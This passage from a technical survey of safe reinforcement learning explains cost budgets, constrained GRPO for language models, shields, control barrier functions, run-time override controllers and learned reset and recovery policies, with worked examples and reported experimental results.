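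The safety percentages make some methods look worse than they were. PPOLag failed only once, with an average cost of 25.3, and PPOPID failed half of the medium-difficulty tests, but its cost never exceeded 26.5. PPOSauté's failures were far larger, with a cost of up to 480.5. PPOSauté was also very sensitive to the discount factor for its budget. On the goal and pushing tasks, a low value made the limit ineffective, and a high value kept the method safe but gave it a negative reward.

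On the hardest version of the task with raised feet, P3O ranked first among the safe methods, but its reward was only 0.1. The other safe methods earned approximately zero, while PPO, which ignored the cost, earned 15.6. The rankings depend on tuning. When the researchers made PPO's updates smaller, PPOLag's reward on the easiest pushing task rose from about 25 to 81, which put it ahead of FOCOPS at about 50.

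The final scores leave out violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured these for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS at the easiest level. On the speed-limit task, all four methods ended within budget, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout, and it barely learned to run. P3O exceeded the budget on that task by an average of more than 25 per episode over all of training. An episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, so the 500 million steps of training contain at least 250,000 episodes, and P3O's total excess cost is more than 6 million. PID control helped, since PPOPID exceeded the budget by less than PPOLag on every task where either method went over.

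The researchers also trained PPOLag with budgets of 15 and 35, and it adapted to each. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward more than loosening it to 35 increased it, as one would expect from the concavity in Paternain and colleagues' proof. The agents did much worse with camera images than with direct measurements of their surroundings. On five of the eight tasks, no method, not even PPO, learned a useful policy from images.

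### Agents that settle for doing nothing

A budget can stop an agent from finding a safe way to do its task. In Bagci and colleagues' simulator, an agent could always decline to launch the mission, which broke no limits and earned about 0.34. In two of the five scenarios, unconstrained PPO found plans that earned about 0.7 with no violations in 200 test missions, though only in three of its six attempts in those scenarios.

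In 30 attempts at the same two scenarios, five constrained methods produced only 3 safe and effective plans. In 23 attempts, the agent did not launch. Two attempts led to violations, and the other two were safe but destroyed no targets.

Unconstrained PPO reached its safe plans by first trying dangerous ones. At the peak, about two thirds of its training missions in the scenario broke a limit. A constrained agent that retreats after its first violations may never reach those safe plans. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan breaks the limits at most 5% of the time takes 59 missions in a row without a violation, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

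The training records support this explanation for one method, which allowed only a small number of violations. During one run in one of these scenarios, it sent the strike aircraft to their target on only 58 of 1,200 exploratory missions, and 55 of those 58 broke a limit. For the other methods, Bagci and colleagues offer the explanation only as a hypothesis. Each agent also had just 8,000 training missions, very few for reinforcement learning, and might have found more of the safe plans with longer training.

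An agent that declines every task never breaks the limits, so its safety record doesn't show whether a safe plan existed. Designers therefore need to measure how often an agent does its task as well as how often it breaks the limits.

### Budgets in language-model training

Developers have also used budgets to train language models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier examples. In Safe RLHF (2023), Dai and colleagues trained a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a separate measure of harm within a limit. Moskovitz and colleagues set limits on each part of a combined reward, so that the model would not raise any one score past the point where it stopped being a good guide to quality.

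Girgis and colleagues add budgets to *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used way to train language models. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The cost of an attempt is 1 if it breaks a given rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the budget is the share of attempts that may break the rule. A designer can set it at 1% without knowing the scale of the reward.

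The obvious way to combine GRPO with multipliers is to subtract the weighted costs from the reward and then divide by the standard deviation of the result. Girgis and colleagues show that this distorts the multipliers. Compared with a method that puts the reward and each cost on the same scale first, the multiplier $\lambda_k$ for rule $k$ effectively becomes

$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

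where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that rule's cost and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the combined score. Suppose half of a large group of attempts succeed, for a reward of 1, and 1 in 100 breaks a rule. The standard deviations are 0.5 for the reward and about 0.1 for the cost. If both have the same multiplier, the reward ends up with five times the weight of the cost. And because $\sigma_S$ depends on every multiplier, raising the price of breaking one rule also changes the effective price of breaking the others.

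Girgis and colleagues standardize the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers, a solution that resembles Li and Shi's. They acknowledge that the result no longer matches the original Lagrangian exactly, but raising a multiplier now has a more predictable effect. They tested this in a grid world where a fifth of the squares were lava and the agent had to keep its battery charged, with a 1% budget for each kind of violation. Training was more stable than with the obvious method. They also report that their method kept to its limits better on a driving benchmark and in mathematical reasoning, with task performance at least as good as before.

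Standardizing doesn't solve the problem of rare violations. If 1 attempt in 100 breaks a rule and the program samples attempts in groups of eight, about 92% of groups contain no violation. Those groups give the model no information about how to avoid violations.

### Why a budget of zero does not prevent all harm

If costs can't be negative, an average cost of zero means the agent never causes harm. A designer who wants to rule out catastrophes might therefore set the budget to zero. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried this with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Both methods brought the average cost down to about 0.5 when that was the budget, but with a budget of zero they still caused violations after training had converged.

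Paternain and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover a budget of zero, because no policy can meet that budget with room to spare. In practice, the agent also gets no warning that it is approaching a forbidden area, because the cost is zero until it enters. As violations become rarer, the agent has fewer examples to learn from.

He and colleagues first tried budgets below zero, which no policy can meet. With a budget of −1, CPO stopped causing violations, but its reward dropped sharply because every update was aimed only at reducing the cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a budget of zero.

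Next, He and colleagues changed the cost itself, assigning a cost to every step that brought the agent closer to the nearest hazard. PPO-Lagrangian then had almost no violations and still earned a good reward. CPO quickly reached zero violations, but at the expense of reward. The same cost signal can therefore suit one algorithm and not another. None of their hand-designed cost functions achieved both zero violations and a good reward.

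AutoCost automatically searches for a better cost function. It adds an extra cost to the original one, calculated by a neural network with only 41 parameters. The search begins with 50 random networks and trains a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each. It keeps the 10% of networks that led to the fewest violations, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. The researchers ran this search on one task, in which a simple robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. Agents trained with the resulting cost function converged to policies with no violations on that task, and also with other robots, obstacles and tasks. Their rewards were comparable to those of agents trained with the original cost.

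The figure of zero violations applies only to the policies after training. Each round of the search trains 100 agents and ranks the cost functions by how many violations remain, so a designer could run such a search only in a simulator. The simulator has to represent the real hazards accurately, or the cost function may keep the robot away from the wrong places.

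## Blocking unsafe actions by rule

A budget limits the average harm an agent causes. A *shield* is a program that checks every action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones before they take effect, including during training. It does the job of the human overseer in *Trial without Error*. Unlike the Blocker, which learned from the overseer's decisions, a classical shield uses a written safety rule and a model of the world, so its designer can prove in advance what it will prevent.

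### How a shield decides what to block

A shield can't just look at what an action does immediately. It has to keep the agent in states from which it can still avoid harm. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a program that builds shields in four steps:

1. The designer writes a model of the world, leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety.
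2. The designer writes the rule, such as "never enter the drop".
3. For each action in each state, the program calculates the risk, which is the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible.
4. The program allows an action only if its risk is no higher than a threshold $\delta$.

The formula for the risk is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

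where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any policy can achieve from there. The program calculates these risks once, before training, and the shield then only has to look them up.

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross this courtyard, moving one square at a time:

| Left | Middle | Right |
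|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | clear |
| start | ice | goal |
| clear | drop | clear |

The ice slopes towards the drop. When the robot tries to leave the ice in any other direction, it slides into the drop 10% of the time. Crossing the ice takes two steps, and going around the top takes four.

From the ice, $p_{\min}$ is 0.1, because the robot has to leave once and can then stay away. From the clear squares, the start and the goal, it is 0. Moving onto the ice has a risk of 0.1, and moving into the drop has a risk of 1. With a threshold of 0, the shield blocks both moves, so the robot has to take the longer route. If somebody pushes the robot onto the ice, no action meets the threshold. TempestPy then allows the least risky actions, here every direction except down.

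If the designer does not know how often the robot slips, they can model each slip as the choice of an opponent who wants the robot to fall. Stepping onto the ice then has a risk of 1, so any threshold below 1 blocks it. This protects the robot however slippery the ice is, but it also keeps the robot off the ice when slips are extremely rare.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields on PPO agents in two small grids, with five runs for each setting. In a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. Unshielded agents earned reasonable rewards but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In a grid patrolled by an opponent, shielded agents with a threshold of 0 quickly learned to reach the goal, while unshielded agents never learned to avoid the opponent. A shield can therefore speed up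 learning, since the agent has less to work out. But these shields had the important advantage of exact models, which the software generated directly from the grids.

### Rules that depend on the past

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, the robot might be allowed to cross a road only after pressing a button, and its position doesn't show whether it has done so. The shield tracks this with an *automaton*, a simple machine that has a fixed number of states and switches between them when certain events happen. This one needs three states: button not pressed, button pressed, and rule broken. The shield combines the automaton's state with the robot's position and avoids rule-breaking combinations just as it avoids the drop.

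Combining the states makes the problem larger, as nine squares and three automaton states give up to 27 combinations. In *RECREG*, a rule for the Atari game Seaquest requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and the rule's automaton has 31 states. Adding this rule to a world of 1,000 states would give up to 31,000 combinations, and each further rule multiplies the number. TempestPy stores every state separately, so it works only for small worlds.

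For Seaquest itself, which has too many possible screens to list, *RECREG* trains a neural network with memory to predict violations. This version earned higher rewards than two competing safe methods and had a low violation rate. But its safety guarantee holds only if the network's predictions are accurate enough.

### Control barrier functions

A robot that moves continuously has no list of squares to check. Its designer can instead define a safety margin $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The shield then limits how fast the margin may shrink:

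$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h$$

The margin is a *control barrier function* if, in every safe state, the robot has some action that satisfies this condition. The constant $\alpha$ is positive. As the margin gets smaller, the limit on how fast it can shrink falls too, so the margin is always at least $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$ and never reaches zero.

Suppose the margin is the delivery robot's distance from the ledge and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach the ledge at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, but only 0.1 metres per second when it is 20 centimetres away. A higher $\alpha$ would let it go faster and brake later.

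If the proposed action breaks the condition, the shield replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it. When the margin's rate of change depends linearly on the action $u$, the condition takes the form $b \cdot u \le c$, and the smallest correction gives

$$u^* = u - \frac{\max(0,\; b \cdot u - c)}{\|b\|^2}\; b$$

In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) derive this formula for a closely related condition. The condition requires a *Lyapunov function*, which measures how far a robot arm is from its intended motion, to shrink at a minimum rate.

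For the robot 2 metres from the ledge, $c$ is 1 and $b$ points towards the ledge. If the agent proposes moving at 1.5 metres per second towards the ledge and 0.8 along it, the shield reduces the first speed to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The formula is quick enough to apply at every step.

It doesn't work when $b$ is zero, meaning the action has no immediate effect on the margin. This happens if the agent controls the robot's acceleration instead of its speed, because the robot's distance from the ledge then shrinks at the current speed whatever the agent does at that instant. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that their filter always has a solution if the system satisfies the condition by itself in all such states.

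The designer of the delivery robot can solve this problem by subtracting the stopping distance from the margin. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop, so the shield has to act at least that far in advance. The correction formula also ignores the limits of the motors, so the designer has to choose a margin that the real robot is strong enough to maintain.

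### Shields that allow or estimate risk

When every useful action has some risk, a threshold of 0 may block all of them. But a higher threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can build up. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot could cross the ice any number of times. If each crossing had a 10% risk of a fall, the robot would have a 65% chance of falling at least once in ten crossings.

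*RECREG* sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the risk of ever breaking the rule during a run and divides it among the steps. At each step, it checks whether the probability of a violation would be below that step's share if the agent took the proposed action and then switched to a fallback policy, which it trains to be as safe as possible. If so, the agent may act. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts instead. If the fallback policy meets the limit $\varepsilon$ from the start, the total risk is provably at most $\varepsilon$, no matter what the agent proposes.

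Equal shares are usually too cautious because an agent can't save its unused shares for later in a run. The practical version therefore subtracts only the immediate risk of each action from the remaining allowance. ProbShield, an earlier method, also lets the agent choose how to divide the remaining risk among possible next states, which gives it many more choices to learn about. On four small tasks, both methods kept to their limits within measurement error, and *RECREG* earned more reward on each, with 26.3 on one task compared with 19.0 for ProbShield.

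This guarantee applies from the beginning of training only if the designer knows the correct probabilities. If not, *RECREG* can estimate them from experience. The proof then requires a number of visits to every action in every state that is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \ln\frac{|A||S|}{\delta'}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps to look ahead, $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error in the risk, and $\delta'$ is the chance that the estimate is wrong. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

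For the courtyard, with 9 squares, 4 actions, 10 steps, an error of 0.01 and $\delta'$ of 0.05, the expression is about 59 million. The proof covers the worst case, and far fewer visits would probably be enough. But the robot would still have to step onto the ice and into the drop many times before the guarantee applied.

*RECREG* can also learn the risk directly, much as a safety critic does, without first estimating the probabilities. Its guarantee then applies only once learning has converged. In tests on small worlds, the method almost always met its safety target, and most of the failures were in the larger of these worlds. These results come from the last 100 training episodes, so they don't show how often the agents broke the rules at the start of training.

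Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, give up more of the guarantee. Their shield needs only a cost signal, and it limits the expected cost, as a constrained MDP does. A critic learns to estimate the lowest future cost after each action. If the agent's mixture of actions would exceed the remaining budget, the shield adds just enough of the safest action to bring it back within the budget. With a starting budget of $x_0$, the expected cost is at most

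$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c$ at 0.99, an error of just 0.01 allows an extra cost of 2.

They tested this on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. The agents stayed within the cost limit throughout training on two running tasks, and after the first few steps on two circling tasks. On a task in which a simple robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, the average cost was below the limit. The robot received less reward on that task than agents trained with CPO or FOCOPS, but those agents exceeded the limit.

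A learned shield probably has the same weakness as the Blocker in Road Runner, because training will push the agent towards any high-reward action that the critic mistakenly rates as safe.

### A shield against penalties and multipliers

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* compares a learned shield with the main alternatives on the same task. An agent drives through a simulated city to a goal that gives a reward of 1, discounted by trip length. In half of the episodes, pedestrians stand on the shortest route. Entering a square with a pedestrian is a violation and ends the episode. On the larger of two maps, the agent must also avoid a military zone. On the smaller map, the car has inertia, so it repeats its previous move 30% of the time regardless of the agent's choice.

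The agent chooses among four *options*, which are ready-made behaviours that last several steps. Each one drives to the next intersection in a given direction. A written rule judges whether each single step is safe, and a critic learns the probability that the whole option will be safe. If each of ten steps is 99% safe, for example, the option is about 90% safe. The shield then changes the agent's probability $\pi(o \mid s)$ of choosing option $o$ to

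$$\pi^+(o \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,o)\;\pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,o')\;\pi(o' \mid s)}$$

This makes dangerous options less likely without ruling them out. If the agent is equally likely to choose a completely safe option and one that is only 1% safe, the shield reduces the chance of the second to about 1%.

The researchers tried six penalties and 16 combinations of budget and step size for the Lagrange multiplier. The table shows the settings they selected, with the total violations over 500,000 training steps. Computing times are in seconds per 100,000 steps.

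| Method | Return, large map | Violations, large map | Return, small map | Violations, small map | Time, large / small map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 139 | 0.70 | 94 | 95 / 108 |
| Multiplier | 0.60 | 773 | 0.72 | 77 | 115 / 112 |
| Shield, critic learns during training | near the best | 83% fewer than multiplier | near the best | 80% fewer than multiplier | 156 / 193 |
| Shield, critic trained beforehand | near the best | almost none | near the best | 99% fewer than multiplier | 104 / 111 |

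No penalty worked on the large map. Agents without one learned to reach the goal, but even a penalty of 0.1 reduced the return to zero, and the penalized agents still had about 140 violations. These agents seem to have learned, again, that doing nothing is safest. The multiplier did no better at combining safety with success. Agents had at least 773 violations in every setting where they reliably reached the goal, and they never reached it in the setting with the fewest violations, 206.

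The fairest comparison uses the shield whose critic learned during training, because the researchers don't state whether they counted violations while pretraining the other critic. Even this shield had an advantage over the agents with penalties. It started with a correct rule and perfect sensors that showed what was in the neighbouring squares, while those agents had to learn about pedestrians by driving into them. The shield required this design work and more computing time, but it prevented most of the violations without making the agent passive.

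Looking beyond the next step also reduced violations. On the small map, the option shield had 75% fewer than a shield that applied the same rule to single steps. A single-step check can come too late, because a car with inertia may not be able to change direction in time once it is next to a pedestrian.

### A hard override on a quadrotor

In *run-time assurance*, a monitor hands control to a simple, trusted controller when the main one is about to do something unsafe. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Learning When to Act* on simulated balancing tasks, including keeping a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) hovering in place. At each decision, the agent chose how hard to push and how long to wait before deciding again. It earned more reward for waiting longer, which saves communication and computing.

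Before each action, a program predicted the drone's tilt at the next decision. If the predicted tilt was more than 9.6°, the trusted controller took over and made its next decision after the shortest possible interval. For comparison, Haroon and colleagues trained other agents with a Lagrange multiplier, which penalized them based on the same prediction but did not override their actions. The table shows how often each agent actually exceeded its tilt limit, averaged over three runs.

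| Task | Override | Multiplier, best version | Multiplier, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0% | 7.95% | 43.49% |
| Cart-pole | 0% | 0% | 0.26% |
| Quadrotor | 0% | 35.40% | 59.35% |

The override did not reduce the agent's performance. With the override, the best quadrotor agents waited an average of 0.28 seconds between decisions, compared with 0.19 seconds with a multiplier. Haroon and colleagues suggest that an agent can choose long intervals when it doesn't have to avoid a penalty. When they removed the override and its penalty from training, the intervals got shorter on all three tasks.

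Tilting past 9.6° is not a crash, though, and episodes ended only at 30°. The multiplier's results also depended on the learning algorithm. These agents used a deep Q-network, but Haroon and colleagues used SAC in a more realistic quadrotor simulation. The agent with a multiplier had no violations there either, and its intervals were just as long. The 35% figure shows how badly a multiplier can fail, but it may not be typical.

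### What "by construction" depends on

With the override, the drone stayed under the 9.6° tilt limit in every test, a result Haroon and colleagues describe as true by construction. The override intervenes whenever it predicts too much tilt, but it uses a simplified model to predict. They prove that, in this model, the trusted controller never increases a combined measure of the drone's deviation from a steady hover. They point out that this alone doesn't keep the tilt under the limit, because the tilt can grow for a while as other deviations shrink. The proof therefore doesn't fully explain why there were no violations.

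Even this proof fails in the more realistic simulation, because at the shortest interval available there, the trusted controller makes small deviations grow in the simplified model. The tests didn't reveal this because the trained agent never triggered the override. When a shield rarely acts, a broken fallback may go unnoticed, so engineers need to test the fallback separately.

The model can also be wrong about the robot or its surroundings. Haroon and colleagues changed the masses in their simulations by up to 30% without updating the controller. With a 30% lighter cart-pole, the override took over on 13.9% of steps and the intervals between decisions fell by 37%, but every episode finished safely. That model was still roughly right, but if the model of the courtyard shows a clear square where there is ice, the shield will let the robot onto it without warning.

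Even with a correct model, a shield can't prevent harms that its rule leaves out. For example, a shield against falls doesn't protect the flowerpots, and neither does a penalty for falls.

The agent must also always have a safe action available. The safety proof for *RECREG* assumes that the fallback policy can meet the risk limit from every starting state. Similarly, a control barrier function exists only if the robot can always keep its safety margin from shrinking too fast. TempestPy can choose the least risky action when none is safe, but that only reduces the harm.

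### What a shield costs the agent

Blocking an action completely can rule out policies the designer would accept. With a budget of 1 fall in 500 trips, the delivery robot could earn 8.4 by mixing its two routes. A shield with a threshold below 1% blocks the short route every time, so the robot earns only 8. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a similar example, in which the best policy within the budget chooses a risky action half the time but a classical shield always blocks it.

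Too many interventions can also leave the agent with little to do. In one pendulum test, Haroon and colleagues made the agent wait 0.4 seconds after every decision. The override intervened on 80.6% of steps, so the trusted controller did most of the balancing and the average interval was only 0.12 seconds.

A more serious problem is that the agent may never learn to be safe by itself. If the shield replaces a dangerous move and the learning algorithm credits the outcome to the agent's original choice, the agent even learns that the dangerous move is fine. This doesn't matter while the shield is running, but some shields need computing power or information that is available only during training, so the agent must act without them afterwards.

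*RECREG* deals with this by assigning a Q-value of zero to every blocked action. Its proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so no blocked action can have a higher Q-value than an allowed one. Shaping rewards can be negative and break this assumption, which is one possible reason an automatically generated potential destabilized learning with this shield.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), the agent learns directly from being stopped. If its proposed action makes failure more likely than letting a fallback policy act immediately, a shield blocks the action and the fallback policy guides the agent to safety. In the agent's training data, however, the intervention appears as a reward of −1 followed by the end of the episode. The delivery robot would therefore learn to avoid the short route as if every attempt had ended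 in a fall, even though it never fell.

They prove two limits for the trained policy $\hat\pi$ when it runs without the shield:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(\hat\pi) \le F(\mu) + \varepsilon$$

Here $V$ is the expected return and $F$ is the probability of failure, with later failures discounted. $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that the shield would ever override the comparison policy $\pi^*$, and $\mu$ is the fallback policy. The error $\varepsilon$ is how far the trained policy's return falls short of the best possible return under the altered rewards.

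Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns can be as high as 100. If the shield would override the best safe policy in 1% of runs, the agent loses at most $2 + \varepsilon$. The trained policy is also about as safe as the fallback policy if $\varepsilon$ is small. To add no more than 1 percentage point to the probability of failure, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.01, which is 0.01% of the maximum return. It is hard to confirm that a neural network has learned to that accuracy.

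In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues' agents had only a small fraction of the unsafe training runs that standard safe methods had, and their final policies could run safely without the shield. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from interventions without causing the harm they prevent. But removing the shield while the agent is still learning can be unsafe. The Pong agent in *Trial without Error* kept attempting catastrophes despite a penalty each time the Blocker stopped it.

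## Learning to get back to a safe state

The designer of a shield has to specify which states are unsafe. A more general rule that doesn't require this list is to let the agent take only actions it can undo. The delivery robot can drive to the end of the street and back, but it can't get back up after falling off the ledge. If it learns how to return to the depot, it also learns which places it can't return from, and it can avoid them.

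Robots also need to undo their actions so that they can train unattended. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that standard training resets the world every 100 to 1,000 steps, typically every few seconds or minutes. If a person has to do this by hand, they can't leave the robot alone even when nothing dangerous happens.

### A second policy for the way back

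Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return to the starting state. The reset policy has its own reward, which is higher the closer it gets to that state, and its own Q-values. If its reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, and we ignore discounting, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent will get back after taking action $a$. Training works as follows:

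1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. If $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. This is an *early abort*.
3. Otherwise the agent takes the action. The reset policy takes over anyway after a fixed number of steps.
4. If the reset policy fails to get back in $N$ attempts in a row, the program asks a person for a manual reset.

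The early abort works like a shield whose rule the agent has learned. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more places, so the forward policy can explore further.

A neural network's estimates can be badly wrong for states it has never seen. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an ensemble, usually of 20 networks that start with different random weights. A pessimistic agent aborts if any network's estimate is below the threshold, and an optimistic agent aborts only if all of them are. A third version uses the average. In a gridworld, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, while the other two failed to solve the task when the threshold was high. The choice among these rules made little difference in simulated robot tasks, but an agent with a single network failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

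In another gridworld experiment, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. In the pushing task, a simulated arm can knock a puck out of its own reach. The method learned this task somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. In a third task, a simulated running robot can fall off a cliff. Here the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned a substantially higher reward, probably because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom.

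A larger $N$ also means fewer manual resets. On the pushing task, allowing four attempts instead of one cut them by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. An agent that cannot get back learns nothing while it keeps trying.

All of these experiments took place in simulation, with ten runs per setting in the gridworlds and five in the robot tasks. The medians reported for the robot tasks include only the runs that solved the task. (In most experiments, all of them did.)

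### How well agents learn without resets

An agent that never resets may also stop practising a task once it succeeds. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to swing a ball into a cup. Without resets, an ordinary agent that catches the ball earns the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it doesn't learn to catch the ball when it starts below the cup. The reset policy solves this by letting the ball drop again.

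Sharma and colleagues distinguish two ways to judge such agents. The *deployment* measure tests the policy from the usual starting states after training, which suits a robot learning to close a door. The *continuing* measure is the average reward over the agent's whole life, which suits a robot that must keep a house clean while it learns. An agent that stays at the goal can do well on the continuing measure but badly on the deployment measure.

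The EARL benchmark has six simulated tasks and resets the world only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The comparison is an ordinary agent trained with roughly a thousand times as many resets. The table shows deployment scores on three tasks, where the maximum is 1.

| Method | Resets | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm | rare | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
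| Forward and reset policies | rare | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL, which also chooses useful starting states | rare | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary algorithm | frequent | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A reset policy made up for the missing resets on two of these tasks but not on the third. Sharma and colleagues suggest that frequent resets keep an agent near the start and the goal, whereas an agent without them drifts into areas where it rarely finds reward. When the agent does learn the task, though, this wandering helps it cope with different starting positions. Starting the mug task from random positions lowered the score of the agent with frequent resets by 37.4%, compared with 14.3% for the agent with a reset policy and 2% for VaPRL.

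### Recovering without going all the way back

A delivery robot that gets too close to the ledge can get back to safety by moving away from it, without returning to the start. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a recovery policy that guides the agent toward a nearby safe state and takes over when a safety critic estimates that a proposed action is too risky.

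The critic and the recovery policy start training before the agent attempts its task, using recordings of violations that the researchers made by, for example, steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. Making these recordings still causes violations, but under controlled conditions. On a task in which a simulated arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. Without recordings, the method did much worse.

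When the recovery policy replaces an action, the program records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task. As with a shield, though, relabelling may leave the task policy unsafe without the recovery policy.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured successes per violation. Their method did 2 to 20 times better than the next best one on six simulated tasks, and 3 times better on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, with three runs per method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't escape it. They suggest that the critic could be used to call for human help in such cases.

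*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finished recovery controller instead of learning one. The controller takes over when a simulated walking robot leaves a safe region around its upright pose, and this region grows during training. PPO assumes that the policy it is improving chose every action, so SafeExplorer uses only the policy's own actions to estimate how to change the policy to earn more reward. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the return of the robot and its recovery controller together. The policy also learns to imitate the controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

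On three simulated robots, this led to 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls during training than ordinary PPO, with rewards at least as high. On one, a four-legged robot called Ant, 8.7% of recoveries still ended in a fall. The designer also has to obtain the recovery controller, which may have caused falls of its own if it also learned by trial and error.

A recovery controller can also make a policy look better than it is. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that frequent use of a fallback may hide that the main policy is getting worse. Engineers therefore need to record how often the fallback acts as well as how often the robot fails.

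### Learning when to ask for a reset

Repeated failure to return is a crude sign that an agent is stuck, since its reset policy may just be bad. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to recognize *irreversible* states, from which the agent can't get back to where it started. When the classifier predicts that the agent is in one, the program asks a person to reset the scene, so no one has to watch the robot in the meantime.

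The person also labels states to train the classifier, but needs to check very few of them. If a state is irreversible, every later state before the reset is irreversible too, so the person only has to find the moment when the agent got stuck. A binary search finds it by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains that moment, and so on. For a recording of 30,000 steps, this takes about 15 labels instead of 30,000.

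The agent also learns to avoid these states. Every step in an irreversible state gives a reward of $R_{\min} - \epsilon$, slightly less than the lowest ordinary reward, and the agent can't leave. An action that leads there therefore has the Q-value

$$Q = \frac{R_{\min} - \epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

which is lower than the return from staying among reversible states forever. The designer doesn't have to work out how large the penalty must be, as long as the agent can avoid getting stuck and the classifier is right.

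On difficult simulated tasks with objects, the agent needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. Xie and colleagues also prove that if the classifier's error is never more than $\delta$, the loss in return is at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min} + \epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The guarantee is weak unless the classifier is extremely accurate. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a very small $\epsilon$, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 200, twice the highest possible return. The error would have to be 0.0001 to limit the loss to 2.

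This agent asks for help once it thinks it is stuck, which is too late if getting stuck means breaking something. Agents that ask a mentor before they act can avoid such damage, and some have safety proofs.

### Robots that reset their own scenes

In 2026, several groups used large AI models to keep real robots practising with little human help. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot doesn't have to restore the scene if it can find something else to practise. After it puts a cube into a bowl, it can practise taking the cube out. A vision-language model, which can interpret images, identifies which tasks from a fixed list are possible in the current scene. The program chooses among them at random, favouring those with low recent success rates. The model then compares pictures from before and after the attempt to judge whether it succeeded.

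The robot arm had eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. In one six-hour run, it made 456 attempts and people had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The longest period without help was 48 minutes. An object had fallen into an awkward position in 21 of the 30 cases, objects were hard to separate in seven, and an object was out of reach in two. None of these listed causes was a serious accident, so the interventions show how often the robot got stuck. Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%.

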